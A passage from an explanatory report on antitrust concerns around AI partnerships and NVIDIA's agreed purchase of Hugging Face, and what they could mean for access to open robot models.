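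A case like this also takes too long to help most robot start-ups that lose access, because they would run out of money long before it ended. An industry association complained to the Commission in March 2013, and the final ruling came more than 13 years later.

### Regulators and AI partnerships

Regulators have started to look at partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, though not at robotics partnerships in particular. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch partners, affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the larger company sensitive information that its competitors can't get.

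Those partnerships linked cloud companies to developers of language models, so the report isn't evidence about Google and Apptronik. Some of the mechanisms are similar, though. Google holds shares in Apptronik, supplies a model that would take work to replace, and receives recordings that other AI developers don't have. One difference is that the essential input Google supplies is the AI itself, while the investors that the FTC staff studied supplied computing power to AI developers.

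*Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. One of the authority's concerns was that companies that control essential inputs for AI models could restrict access to protect themselves from competition. For a robot maker, a VLA could become such an input. The authority had not formally acted when Kirkwood wrote in December 2025.

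### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Open models are the main alternative for companies that Google turns away, and many developers get them from Hugging Face. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion to employee retention, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

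NVIDIA said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used Hugging Face and had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. The site hosts copies of the robot models GR00T and π0.5, and Hugging Face develops LeRobot, the software that many hobbyists and laboratories use to run open robot models. NVIDIA already has the GR00T models and the Jetson computers, and the deal would add LeRobot and a main distribution channel for open robot models.

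The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials also want to know how NVIDIA could use the platform to harm rivals. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and an inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The inquiry covers AI in general, but it is the regulatory action with the clearest consequences for open robot models.

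NVIDIA could gain an advantage without deleting anyone's model. It could show GR00T first in search results, or make LeRobot run best on Jetson and leave support for other chips to volunteers. Fewer people might then find rivals' models or get them working. NVIDIA might also see which robot models are becoming popular before its competitors do.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to models, clouds and chips from across the industry, and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it. NVIDIA has some reason to keep this promise, since it could lose chip customers if it drove π0.5 off the site. It would lose much less by favouring its own chips over a competitor's, so robot developers should expect problems there first.

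Developers can also leave more easily than phone makers could leave the Play Store. If a model's licence permits it, another site can host a copy. LeRobot is open source, so other programmers could continue it separately, but they would also need to keep the datasets available, and someone would have to pay for storage and maintenance. A laboratory that depends on a model could start by keeping its own copy of the weights, the code and the recordings used to adapt it.
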